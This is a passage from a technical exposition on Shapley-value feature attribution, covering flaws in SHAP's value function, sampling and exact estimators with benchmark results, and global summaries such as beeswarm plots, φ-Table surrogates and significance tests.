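|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model always returns 1 when x1 is 1, so at (1, 1) changing x2 alone has no effect, while changing x1 alone raises the prediction to 1.5. Yet the Shapley value is 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. If x1 appears first, the expected prediction rises from 0.75 to 1, and if x1 appears after x2, the expected prediction falls from 1.25 to 1, so the average change is 0. If x2 appears first, it raises the expected prediction by 0.5, and if it appears second, it changes nothing, so its average is 0.25.

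Létoffé and colleagues prove that such cases exist much more widely. For any number of binary features from four upwards, there is a classifier in which a feature that plays no part in determining the prediction has the largest absolute Shapley value. They also construct regression models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs, yet the decisive feature has a Shapley value of zero. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often trained models behave this way. A later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), calls for a reassessment of the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. The proofs justify checking such findings, especially those that treat a value of zero as proof of no effect, but not presuming that they are wrong.

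The proposed repairs keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduces several candidates and studies how hard they are to compute. The version in the 2026 overview is

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For a regression model, "guarantees" means that the prediction stays within a chosen tolerance. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), a feature gets credit for making a set of fixed features sufficient to guarantee the prediction. In the two-feature model, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0 if the tolerance is small. With a tolerance of 0.6, fixing x2 at 1 is also sufficient because the prediction can then only be 1 or 1.5, so each feature gets 1/2.

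Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a tool that computes these corrected scores, with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They measured how closely the two tools agreed on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on the small iris flower dataset and 0 for a neural network on the digits, and it was below 0.5 for most datasets. The comparison confirms that the choice of value function matters, but it can't show which ranking is better because the two tools define importance differently.

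The corrected scores are also never negative, because fixing more features can make an insufficient set sufficient but not the reverse. At (1, 1, −1) in the running example, with a tolerance below 1, only fixing all three features guarantees the prediction of 5. Each feature therefore gets a score of 1/3, and a reader cannot tell from the scores which features raise the prediction and which lower it.

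## Computing Shapley values when there are many features

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the value function v(S) for all 2^p subsets of the p features. That is 8 subsets in the running example, about a billion with 30 features, and about 10^30 with 100. At a thousandth of a second per subset, 30 features would take about 12 days. If 50 background rows supply the missing feature values, evaluating one subset takes 50 model evaluations. The budgets below are numbers of subset evaluations.

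### Permutation sampling

Instead of averaging over all orders of revealing the features, permutation sampling uses a random sample of orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from v of the empty set, reveal the features one at a time and evaluate v after each.
3. Credit each change in v to the feature just revealed.
4. Repeat for M orders and average the credits of each feature.

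Each order takes p − 1 new evaluations, because the first and last subsets are always the same.

The averages over M sampled orders are unbiased, with a standard error of s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of a feature's credit across orders. In the running example at (1, 1, −1), x2 adds 4/3 in every order, so a single order gives its exact Shapley value. x3 gets a credit of 0 in half of the orders and −1 in the other half, so s is 1/2 and the standard error after 100 orders is 0.05. The noise comes from interactions, since a feature that doesn't interact with others gets the same credit in every order, provided that the background rows stay the same.

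If the true Shapley value φ is small, this noise can reverse its sign. For large M,

probability of a wrong sign ≈ Φ(−|φ|·√M / s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, a true value of 0.02 gets the wrong sign 34 percent of the time after 100 orders. Reducing this to 2.5 percent takes about 2,400 orders, or 240,000 subset evaluations for 100 features. A value half as large needs four times as many, in line with the general rule, which Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, cite for sampling methods, that the budget grows with 1/error². An estimate within two standard errors of zero therefore has no dependable sign. Such estimates tend to become more common as features multiply, because more attributions have to share the same difference between the prediction and its average.

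### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, estimates all the Shapley values together with a weighted regression:

minimise Σ over S of w(S)·[ v(S) − v(empty set) − Σ over j in S of φj ]²

w(S) = 1 / ( |S|·(p − |S|)·number of subsets of size |S| )

The φj must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. As Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain, a theorem from 1988 guarantees that the solution over all subsets consists of the exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP approximates this solution in three steps:

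1. Draw m subsets, favouring very small and very large ones.
2. Evaluate v on each.
3. Solve the regression on this sample.

The weights favour very small and very large subsets because these come closest to isolating single features. With 10 features, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. The typical error still falls only as 1/√m, but each evaluation helps estimate every φj, whereas in permutation sampling it affects the estimates for only two features.

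### Better samples: pairs and leverage scores

In paired sampling, the software evaluates each subset together with its complement, the set of all other features. In the running example, v is 14/3 for {x1} and 4 for {x2, x3}. Under the regression model, the difference of 2/3 equals φ1 − φ2 − φ3. The three Shapley values sum to 7/3, so adding the two equations gives 2·φ1 = 3, and φ1 is exactly 3/2. The pair {x2} and {x1, x3} gives φ2 = 4/3 in the same way, and the total then gives φ3 = −1/2.

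The same calculation works for any model without interactions among three or more features. With 100 features, it takes 200 subset evaluations instead of 10^30.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairs also help when there are larger interactions. Any value function is the sum of two parts:

odd part at S = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

even part at S = [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ] / 2

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Reversing any order of the features flips the sign of each feature's credit from the even part, so the credits from the two orders cancel. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired sampling splits the regression into separate problems for the odd and even parts, so the even part can't distort the estimates.

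In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), Musco and Witter choose subsets by their leverage, which measures how much the regression's fit depends on each subset's row. Sampling rows in proportion to their leverage gives a nearly optimal fit with a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than p. Calculating leverage normally requires all 2^p rows, but Musco and Witter derive a simple formula for this regression. Their method, Leverage SHAP, in effect picks a subset size, with every size equally likely, and then draws a random subset of that size. With 100 features, sampling by the Kernel SHAP weights would instead select size 1 about 25 times as often as size 50.

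### Better surrogates: trees and OddSHAP

Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP fit a linear function to v, so large interactions remain as noise. Another approach fits boosted trees to the sampled subsets, with one yes-or-no input for the presence of each feature, and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly. If the trees fit v imperfectly, the result is biased however large the sample. Regression MSR corrects this bias by also estimating the Shapley values of the difference between v and the trees' predictions.

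Adding interaction terms to the regression avoids the bias, but 100 features have 161,700 possible interactions of three features. OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, selects only a few of them. Its terms are functions that equal 1 if S contains an even number of the features in some set T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Replacing S with its complement flips the sign of such a function only if T has an odd number of features, so OddSHAP can ignore all other terms. It works as follows:

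1. Evaluate m subsets in complementary pairs.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results and extract the largest interactions with an odd number of features.
3. Fit the odd part of v with one term for each feature plus the selected interactions, about m/10 terms in total.
4. Calculate each Shapley value from the coefficients β as φj = −2·Σ βT/|T|, where the sum runs over the sets T that contain j.

If m is less than 10·p, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees.

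Fumagalli and colleagues tested eight models with 14 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions of each. The table shows results at about 100 subset evaluations per feature, with the squared error as a percentage of that of permutation sampling:

| Data | Features | Subset evaluations | Leverage SHAP | Regression MSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (language model) | 14 | 1,440 | 12% | 5% | 7% |
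| Cancer diagnosis | 30 | 2,281 | 29% | 273% | 4% |
| Health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Crime rates | 101 | 11,126 | 28% | 21% | 5% |

OddSHAP had the best average rank of 11 methods. On the crime data, permutation sampling would need roughly 20 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP's accuracy, assuming that permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations.

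Mean squared error is a poor guide to whether small attributions have the right sign. For the crime model, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13, so a typical error was 0.36 in the units of the model's output. An attribution much smaller than that could easily have the wrong sign. With permutation sampling, the typical error was 1.6.

Knowing more about the interactions can reduce the error further, but a wrong assumption can make it much larger. A fixed sampling design by Zhou and colleagues assumes that interactions involve at most four features. Its squared error was about one seventh of OddSHAP's on the cancer data but 35 times as large as OddSHAP's on the language model, where interactions among five or more features matter.

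### Choosing the next subset from the results so far

All of these methods distinguish subsets only by size, so they treat important and unimportant features alike, regardless of earlier evaluations. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier results to choose each subset. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives every unseen subset a predicted value and a normal distribution around it. The surrogate assumes that the correlation between two subsets' values is a product of factors, one for each feature that belongs to only one of the subsets. ShaplEIG estimates these factors from the data, and a factor close to 1 means that the feature hardly affects v.

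Since Shapley values are weighted sums of the values of v, the surrogate also gives a joint normal distribution for all of them. ShaplEIG repeatedly evaluates v on the subset with the largest expected reduction in this distribution's uncertainty, then updates the surrogate. Each estimated Shapley value comes with a standard deviation. For example, if the estimate is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the Shapley value has a 93 percent probability of being positive, provided the surrogate's assumptions hold.

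Refitting the surrogate after every evaluation is slow. In tests reported in *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), a ShaplEIG run with 2,048 evaluations took up to 23 hours, not counting the evaluations themselves. ShapleyOG applies the same idea to the odd part of v, which halves the number of data points. It refits the surrogate only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, with quick updates in between. These and other changes reduced this overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634, depending on the model. For a crime model with 101 features, it fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. Its squared error was on average 1.03 times that of ShaplEIG.

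Rundel and colleagues then compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive methods on 15 models with 13 to 111 features and budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations. On average, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget, and it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. Non-adaptive methods did better on some models with at most 20 features, especially at large budgets.

Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how long each model evaluation takes. OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when an evaluation took 0.01 seconds, but from 0.1 seconds upwards ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor in the same total time. The difference is due to ShapleyOG's overhead, which was about a minute for the larger models at 2,048 evaluations. The evaluations themselves took 20 seconds in total at 0.01 seconds each, and more than three minutes at 0.1 seconds each. At 8,192 evaluations,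 the overhead grew to about 15 minutes.

### Exact values for trees

Shapley values for tree models can be computed without sampling. A tree is a sum of rules, one for each leaf, and each rule tests only the features on the path to that leaf. Suppose one leaf adds 10 points of risk for smokers over 60, and all other leaves add nothing. If the patient is a 70-year-old smoker and the background row is a 40-year-old non-smoker, the leaf applies only when both features come from the patient, so each feature gets 5 points. If the background row is a 40-year-old smoker, age gets all 10 points. Averaging over these two rows gives 7.5 points for age and 2.5 for smoking.

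In general, let a be the number of features on the path for which only the patient's value passes the tests, and b the number for which only the background value passes. If each remaining feature passes with either value, a leaf with value c contributes

c·(a − 1)!·b! / (a + b)! to each of the a features

−c·a!·(b − 1)! / (a + b)! to each of the b features

and zero to all others. If some feature fails with both values, the leaf contributes nothing. The computation grows with the number of leaves and background rows. The number of features in the dataset has no direct effect.

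TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for tree ensembles, includes this calculation and a second version that needs no background rows. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the second version averages over both branches, weighting each by the share of training observations that went down it. Its value function differs from the marginal one, so the two versions can disagree when features are correlated. For T trees with L leaves and depth D, the second version takes on the order of T·L·D² steps. With 500 trees, 64 leaves and depth 6, that is about 1.2 million steps per prediction, whether the data have 20 features or 20,000.

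Later work made TreeSHAP faster. Linear TreeSHAP, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, removes one factor of D from the running time. It recovers the coefficients of a polynomial, which Mohammadi and colleagues point out can amplify rounding errors. Two methods from 2026, TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP, replace that step with numerical integration. GPUTreeShap runs TreeSHAP on graphics processors, and its developers reported speeds up to 19 times those of a 40-core CPU machine.

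### Owen's integral and product games

Numerical integration is possible because of a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972:

φj = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (expected change in v from adding j, if every other feature is present with probability t) dt

In general, the expectation inside the integral still covers 2^(p−1) subsets. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) therefore samples subsets at 21 values of t. On data with 121 features, this took 5 minutes for boosted trees and 28 minutes for a neural network. In this paper, v(S) is the accuracy of a model that uses only the features in S, so a positive Shapley value means the feature improves accuracy, not that it raises predictions.

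For some models, the expectation has a simple formula. In a product game, each feature in S multiplies v(S) by its own factor uj, so that

φj = (uj − 1)·∫ from 0 to 1 of Π over k ≠ j of (1 − t + t·uk) dt

If all factors are positive, φj has the same sign as uj − 1. For example, if three features multiply a patient's hazard (the momentary risk of death) by 2, 3 and 0.5, starting from 1, the formula gives 17/12, 13/6 and −19/12. These add up to 2, the difference between the final hazard of 3 and the initial 1.

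QuadraSHAP evaluates the integral as a weighted sum of the integrand at a few values of t. Using half as many values as there are features gives an exact result, apart from rounding. If the user accepts a small error, QuadraSHAP calculates in advance how many values will keep the error within that limit. The method covers Cox survival models on the hazard scale, logistic regression on the odds scale, some kernel methods, and decision trees written as sums of rules. With several background rows, it averages the Shapley values from one product game per row.

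In the largest test, Mohammadi and colleagues explained a Cox model of brain tumour survival with 396,065 features and 30 background patients. The exact calculation needed 198,033 values of t and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a tolerance of one millionth, 41 to 53 values were enough, and the time fell to 0.36 seconds.

For this model, the method is needed only on the hazard scale, because the logarithm of the hazard is a weighted sum and its Shapley values are bj·(xj − mean of xj). Even precisely computed attributions may not be reliable as statements about the disease, because the model learned its 396,065 coefficients from 383 patients, too few for the data alone to determine most of the coefficients' signs.

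### Learned explainers

A service that has to explain millions of predictions can train a neural network to produce the attributions. Jethani and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as FastSHAP. The network takes an observation and returns an attribution for each of the p features. Training minimises the squared error of Kernel SHAP's regression over many observations and feature subsets, so it needs no precomputed Shapley values. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the network and no further evaluations of the original model, but its accuracy is not guaranteed.

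Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, try to estimate Shapley values without running the model. Their network takes only a table of feature values and the model's predictions. They trained it on synthetic datasets with known Shapley values and apply it to new data. The table doesn't uniquely determine the Shapley values. For example, if x2 is a copy of x1, the models f = x1 and f = x2 make the same predictions but have different marginal Shapley values.

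On 11 real datasets with 4 to 10 features, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's attributions and the exact Shapley values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90. Accuracy fell as the number of features rose. On synthetic data with 50 features, the mean correlation with Kernel SHAP was 0.13. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend the method for datasets with about eight features or fewer.

Even with few features, an estimated Shapley value can have the wrong sign. In a four-feature model of health insurance coverage, ExplainerPFN reversed three of the four signs for one person, including the sign of the largest value. Giving the estimator a few true Shapley values helps a great deal. A general-purpose model for tabular data that received ten reference explanations usually became more accurate as the number of features grew.

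### Groups of features

Treating each group of features as a single player reduces the number of subsets. A hundred features in 10 groups have 1,024 subsets of groups. In their tests on an image model, for example, Fumagalli and colleagues used the 16 squares of a 4 × 4 grid as features instead of pixels. Each group gets one signed number, in which positive and negative contributions from its features can cancel.

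Owen values, which are separate from Owen's integral formula, divide each group's total among its members. They average each feature's contribution over only the orders that keep the members of every group together. Computing them for 10 groups of 10 features takes about 5.2 million subset evaluations. If a hierarchy repeatedly splits the features into equal halves, the number of evaluations grows roughly with p², which is about a million for 1,024 features.

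However, grouping features changes the answer, so Owen values are not approximations of Shapley values. Suppose that v(S) is 1 if S contains x1 and at least one of x2 and x3, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If x1 and x2 form a group, the Owen values are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. x3 loses its credit because it is now added only when x1 and x2 are both present or both absent, and it doesn't change v in either case. Correlated measurements or the words of a sentence may have a natural grouping, but another analyst could choose a different one.

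### Long texts

Texts can have thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. SPEX (Kang et al., 2025) assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of the 2^p possible terms in the expansion that OddSHAP uses are large. It masks parts of the text in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, so a decoding algorithm can identify the large terms from relatively few model runs. Kang and colleagues reported that SPEX scales to about 1,000 input features, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that measure interactions.

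ProxySPEX, a 2025 method by Butler and colleagues, finds the large terms by fitting boosted trees to the outputs for masked texts. OddSHAP uses it for the same purpose. ProxySPEX relies on the observation that when a set of features has a large interaction, smaller sets of those features usually have large effects too. Butler and colleagues reported that it needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Both methods assume that a few terms are enough, so they can miss many small effects that add up.

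### What is practical

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for tree models with almost any number of features. They are also practical to compute for models with a product structure, on the output scale where that structure holds.

For other models that take about 0.01 seconds or less per subset evaluation, OddSHAP is a good choice up to about 100 features. At 100 subset evaluations per feature and 0.01 seconds each, a model with 100 features needs 100 seconds per explanation, or about 28 hours for 1,000 explanations. With 50 background rows, one explanation takes 500,000 model evaluations, compared with 101 for forward marginal effects for the same observation.

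If an evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more, for example because it involves a large network or retraining, ShapleyOG makes better use of a few thousand evaluations. Rundel and colleagues also ran it on a model with 1,024 features, but it is not yet clear whether it remains more accurate at that size.

Computing a separate Shapley value for each of thousands of tokens remains impractical for models that must be run repeatedly. At 100 evaluations per token and one second per evaluation, a text of 4,000 tokens would take more than four days. Grouping the tokens into 200 sentences reduces this to five to six hours. A sparse method such as SPEX may need fewer evaluations, but 4,000 separate tokens are well beyond the length that Kang and colleagues reported for it.

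## Global tables that put direction beside importance

Shapley values for 100 features and 1,000 observations fill a table with 100,000 signed numbers. To turn it into a global ranking, analysts usually average the absolute values in each column:

importance of xj = (1/n) · Σ |φij|

where φij is the Shapley value of feature j for observation i. The result is in the units of the prediction. If age has a mean absolute Shapley value of 4 mmHg in a blood pressure model, it contributes 4 mmHg to a typical prediction, in one direction or the other.

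Averaging the signed values would not recover the direction, because positive and negative contributions cancel. In a linear model, the Shapley value is bj·(xj − mean of xj), which averages zero over the data whatever the coefficient bj. The same happens in every additive model, and in any model whose features are independent. The running example, f = 2·x1 + 4·x2² + x1·x3, gives:

| Feature | Mean Shapley value | Mean absolute Shapley value | Coefficient in the best linear summary |
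|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0 | 16/9 | 0 |
| x1 | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| x3 | 0 | 2/9 | 0 |

A mean absolute value also doesn't show how common an effect is. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease that adds 10 percentage points to their predicted risk. The disease then has a mean absolute Shapley value of about 0.2 points, the same as a condition that half of the patients have and that adds only 0.4 points.

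### Beeswarm plots

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, plotted the individual Shapley values instead of averaging them, partly to find risk factors for death that are rare but have large effects. Their beeswarm plot, also called a SHAP summary plot, has one row per feature, in order of mean absolute Shapley value. Each dot in a row is one observation, positioned horizontally by its Shapley value and coloured on a scale from blue for low feature values to red for high ones. The plots in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) also show missing values in black.

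The colours show the direction. If the red dots are on the right and the blue dots on the left, high values of the feature go with higher predictions. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) interprets a plot for California house prices this way, finding that low median incomes lower the prediction and high ones raise it, whichever method handles the missing data. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026), which concerns heavy trucks, also describes the plot as showing both direction and size.

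In the running example, this reading works for x1, whose red dots lie between 1.5 and 2.5 and blue dots between −2.5 and −1.5. For x2, the red and blue dots coincide at 4/3, and the dots for the middle value are at −8/3. For x3, both colours appear on both sides of zero. The plot correctly suggests that x2 and x3 have no overall direction, but it doesn't show that the effect of x3 depends on x1.

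The colours can be neatly sorted even when a feature's effect changes direction. An example is the function f = 2·x3 − 3·x1·x3 from the discussion of explanation cards, where each feature is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The Shapley value of x3 is x3·(2 − 1.5·x1). The factor in brackets is always positive, so every red dot is on the right and every blue dot is on the left. But the slope in x3 is 2 − 3·x1, which is −1 when x1 is 1, so raising x3 lowers the prediction for a third of the observations.

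*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes SHAP as a very useful approximation of first-order (single-feature) effects, but concludes that fully understanding a black-box model requires treating interactions more carefully. Lundberg and colleagues had already introduced SHAP interaction values, which split each attribution into the feature's own effect and its share of each pairwise interaction. For the function above, these values would separate 2·x3 from −1.5·x1·x3. With p features, the output grows to p² numbers per observation, or 110,889 for the 333 features in their kidney disease dataset.

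Few applied papers go beyond the summary plot. *CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) examined 33 biomedical papers from the first week of April 2024 that used SHAP. Of these, 85 percent had a summary plot, but 82 percent had no dependence plot, which shows a feature's Shapley values against the feature's values. Most papers that displayed only some of their features chose a number such as 10 or 20 without justifying it.

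### A signed coefficient for each important feature

The method in *φ-Table* adds a direction to each row of the ranking, together with information about how far to trust it:

1. Compute Shapley values for a sample of m observations and keep the k features with the largest mean absolute values.
2. Rescale these features and the model's predictions to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Fit a linear surrogate to the predictions by least squares.
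4. Report each coefficient with its standard error, 95 percent interval and p-value. If the interval includes zero, label the direction "ambiguous".
5. Report the surrogate's fidelity and the stability of its coefficients.

The standard errors allow for a surrogate that fits worse in some regions than in others, because the surrogate's errors come from curves and interactions in the model, which are rarely spread evenly over the data.

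Fidelity is the share of variance in the model's predictions that the surrogate explains. It equals 1 minus the uninterpreted variation ratio from the discussion of additive surrogates.

To measure stability, the software draws m rows at random with replacement, refits the surrogate and compares the coefficients. It repeats this many times:

D = length of (new coefficients − original coefficients) / length of original coefficients

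stability = average of 1/(1 + D)

If the original coefficients are 0.6 and 0.8 and a resample gives 0.6 and 0.7, D is 0.1 and the resample contributes 0.91 to the average. A stability of 1 means the coefficients never change.

With k = 2, the table for the running example lists x2 first, with a coefficient of 0, and x1 second, with a coefficient of 0.63. Its fidelity is 0.40. *φ-Table* uses a similar function, also a squared term plus a linear one, to prove that the feature ranked first in importance can have a coefficient of exactly zero.

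#### Why the table needs both fidelity and stability

A surrogate's coefficients can be stable even when it approximates the model poorly. In a large sample from the running example, resampling barely changes the coefficient of 0.63, but the surrogate leaves 60 percent of the variance in the model's predictions unexplained.

High fidelity does not guarantee stable coefficients either. *φ-Table* shows this with f = x1 + x2, where the two features have correlation r. The surrogate fits perfectly, but an error in the features' correlations with the predictions can cause an error 1/(1 − r) times as large in the coefficients, as discussed earlier. Resampling would not reveal this instability here, because every resample fits x1 + x2 exactly. It can reveal the instability only when the surrogate fits imperfectly. For example, with 100 observations, a correlation of 0.999 and a fidelity of 0.96,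 each coefficient is about 0.49 with a standard error of about 0.45, so the sign of each is uncertain.

#### Results on synthetic and real data

The first experiment in *φ-Table* used a known function and eight features: two with linear effects, one with a symmetric effect, an interacting pair, two correlated with other features, and one that was pure noise. Over 100 repetitions, the rank correlation between importance and the absolute size of the surrogate's coefficients was 0.464. On average, 55.6 percent of the selected features had no clear direction, partly because most of the features were designed without one. The signs were always right for the two linear features, but the surrogate gave a strong direction to 7.3 percent of the features that had none.

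A second experiment trained a random forest on the real feature values of seven datasets, with outcomes generated from a formula. The reference coefficients came from a surrogate fitted to the forest's predictions for the full dataset. Coefficients from a smaller sample had the same sign as the reference in 91 to 100 percent of cases for six datasets, and in 75 percent for California Housing. The 95 percent intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97 percent of the time for those six datasets, and 75 percent of the time for California Housing. The experiment tests whether a sample recovers the linear summary of the forest, not whether the forest learned the correct directions of the features' effects.

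With the original outcomes, the datasets differed widely:

| Dataset | Features with a clear direction | Fidelity | Average width of the intervals | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 100% | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| California Housing | 88% | 0.80 | 1.71 | 0.64 |
| Bike Sharing | 64% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

The power plant model is almost linear, so four coefficients describe it well. For bike rentals, the coefficients are fairly stable but describe less than half of the variation in the predictions. For California, the fidelity is good, but at least some coefficients change a lot between samples. *φ-Table* also reports that ranking by importance and ranking by coefficient give the same top features for the power plant. This is bound to happen because the dataset has only four features, and a list of five includes them all.

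One of the tables for California looks like this:

| Feature | Mean absolute Shapley value | Coefficient | 95% interval | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 | 0.99 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 | 0.15 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 | 0.98 |
| Longitude | 0.099 | −0.574 | −0.606 to −0.541 | 0.98 |
| House age | 0.081 | 0.146 | 0.133 to 0.158 | 0.97 |

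Average occupancy, the number of people per household, ranks second, but its direction is "ambiguous". The effect may change direction, or outliers may obscure a steady trend. A few districts in this dataset have recorded averages in the hundreds, and these can dominate a least-squares line even if the predictions fall steadily over the ordinary range. An effect curve would show which explanation is right.

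A label with high stability can also mislead. In a table for data on the heating needs of buildings, relative compactness has a coefficient of −0.716 and a stability of 0.92. The table also includes surface area, and because all the buildings have the same volume, surface area determines compactness. The coefficient therefore describes a change in compactness with surface area held fixed, which cannot happen in the data.

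#### Sensitivity to the settings

Adding features to a table can make it less clear. For bike rentals, the top three features all had clear directions in every repetition. With seven features, only 70 percent did, and stability fell from 0.96 to 0.82, while fidelity rose only from 0.43 to 0.46.

Ranking the features takes few observations. The top five features by Shapley values for 50 observations overlapped, on average, by at least 92 percent with the top five for up to 600. The choice of value function affects the ranking more. In tests with neural networks, the top fives from conditional and marginal Shapley values overlapped by only 52 to 70 percent.

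A more accurate model can be harder to summarise. On the bike data, gradient boosting explained 93 percent of the variance in the outcomes, but the surrogate captured only 44 percent of the variance in the model's predictions. For a support vector machine, the figures were 60 and 59 percent.

#### What the table leaves out

The method covers only regression. For classification, the analyst would have to choose whether to measure effects in probabilities or log-odds, which can give different effect sizes. The intervals treat the selected features as if the analyst had chosen them in advance. They also hold the model fixed, so they do not reflect how much retraining would change the coefficients.

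The experiments used tables of at most seven rows, and short tables become riskier as the number of features grows. The coefficients of the selected features absorb the effects of correlated features that the table omits. Suppose that a model adds x1 and subtracts 0.3 times each of 14 other features. All features are standardised, and each of the 14 has a correlation of 0.5 with x1 but is otherwise unrelated to the rest. A table of five features contains x1 and four of the others. Before rescaling of the predictions, the coefficient of x1 is

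1 − 10·0.3·0.5 = −0.5

The table would report a negative direction for x1, although raising x1 alone always raises the prediction. The fidelity would be 0.69, and the coefficients would be stable in a large sample, so neither diagnostic would reveal the wrong sign. The average marginal effect of x1, which needs no surrogate, would correctly be 1.

### Profiles based on slopes and curvature

Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, replace the single importance score with four scores for models that have usable derivatives:

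- Impact is the average absolute slope.
- Volatility is the variance of the slope across observations.
- Non-linearity is the average absolute second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes as the feature itself changes.
- Interaction measures how fast the slope changes as each other feature changes, in absolute value, added up over those features.

For the running example, without the rescaling of inputs that the method normally applies first, the scores are:

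| Feature | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction | Average slope (not part of the method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 | 5.33 | 42.67 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The profile separates the curved effect of x2 from the interaction of x3, which a ranking cannot do. None of the four scores has a sign, but together they can show that an overall direction exists, because

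(average slope)² ≥ impact² − volatility

For x1, the right-hand side is 3.33, so the average slope must be at least 1.83 or at most −1.83. For x2 and x3, the right-hand side is negative, so the average slope could be zero, and in both cases it is. Averaging the slopes before taking absolute values would show the sign without more gradient passes.

Najafi and colleagues tested the scores on simulated loan data in which both young and old applicants were riskier. Age's mean absolute Shapley value of 4.5 does not show this U shape, but its non-linearity score was 6.0, compared with 0.1 for income. In another simulation, the scores indicated one curved effect and one interaction. Adding a squared term and a product term to a linear model raised the variance it explained from 1 to 70 percent. The coefficients of those two terms would each have a sign.

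For p features, the first three scores need about p second derivatives per observation, but the interaction score needs about p², or a million for 1,000 features. The method also converts each feature to ranks between 0 and 1, so an impact of 4 is no longer an effect per year of age or per kilogram. ReLU units have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so the software temporarily replaces them with a smooth function, which can shift the predictions slightly.

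### Regressing Shapley values on feature values

Kim and colleagues' CLE-SH software describes the pattern in a dependence plot in words. It first sets how many features to report, between 10 and 20 by default, by testing for significant gaps between neighbouring features in the ranking. For a feature with few distinct values, it tests whether the Shapley values in each category are mostly positive or mostly negative, and whether the categories differ. For a continuous feature, it fits a straight line, a parabola and an S-shaped curve to the Shapley values, and keeps the significant fit with the smallest error.

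Across five biomedical datasets with 12 to 283 features, the S-shaped curve fitted best for 39 of 51 continuous features, the parabola for nine and the line for three. An S-shaped curve only rises or only falls, so most of these features had a single direction in the fitted summary. The comparison understates how often effects are linear, because the S-shaped curve has four adjustable numbers to the line's two and can match any line by stretching until it is almost straight.

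The software also looks for each selected feature's strongest interaction. In the metabolic syndrome data, the Shapley values for waist circumference seemed to rise in stages. Separating men from women showed two different S-shaped curves, which a single curve for everyone would have blurred together.

The fitted curves describe Shapley values. When features interact, a feature's Shapley value can rise while the prediction falls, as in the beeswarm example above. Kim and colleagues also warn that p-values shrink as the sample grows, so negligible effects can be statistically significant in very large datasets. They recommend the software for exploration before a final analysis.

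### Significance tests for many features

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, test whether each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. For every observation in a test set, they replace the feature with a reference value, such as its mean in the training data, and calculate

change in loss = L(y, f(x with the reference value in place of xj)) − L(y, f(x))

They call this quantity a "feature effect", but its sign concerns accuracy, as with permutation importance, and not the direction of the prediction.

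The importance score is the median change in loss. To test whether it is above zero, Giesecke and colleagues count the observations for which masking the feature increases the loss. If the median is zero, this count behaves like the number of heads in fair coin tosses, which gives exact p-values without assumptions about the model or the shape of the distribution. With 7,500 test observations and a 5 percent error rate, masking has to increase the loss for about 51 percent of observations for the result to be significant. Dividing the error rate by 1,000, to allow for 1,000 features, raises this threshold only to about 52 percent.

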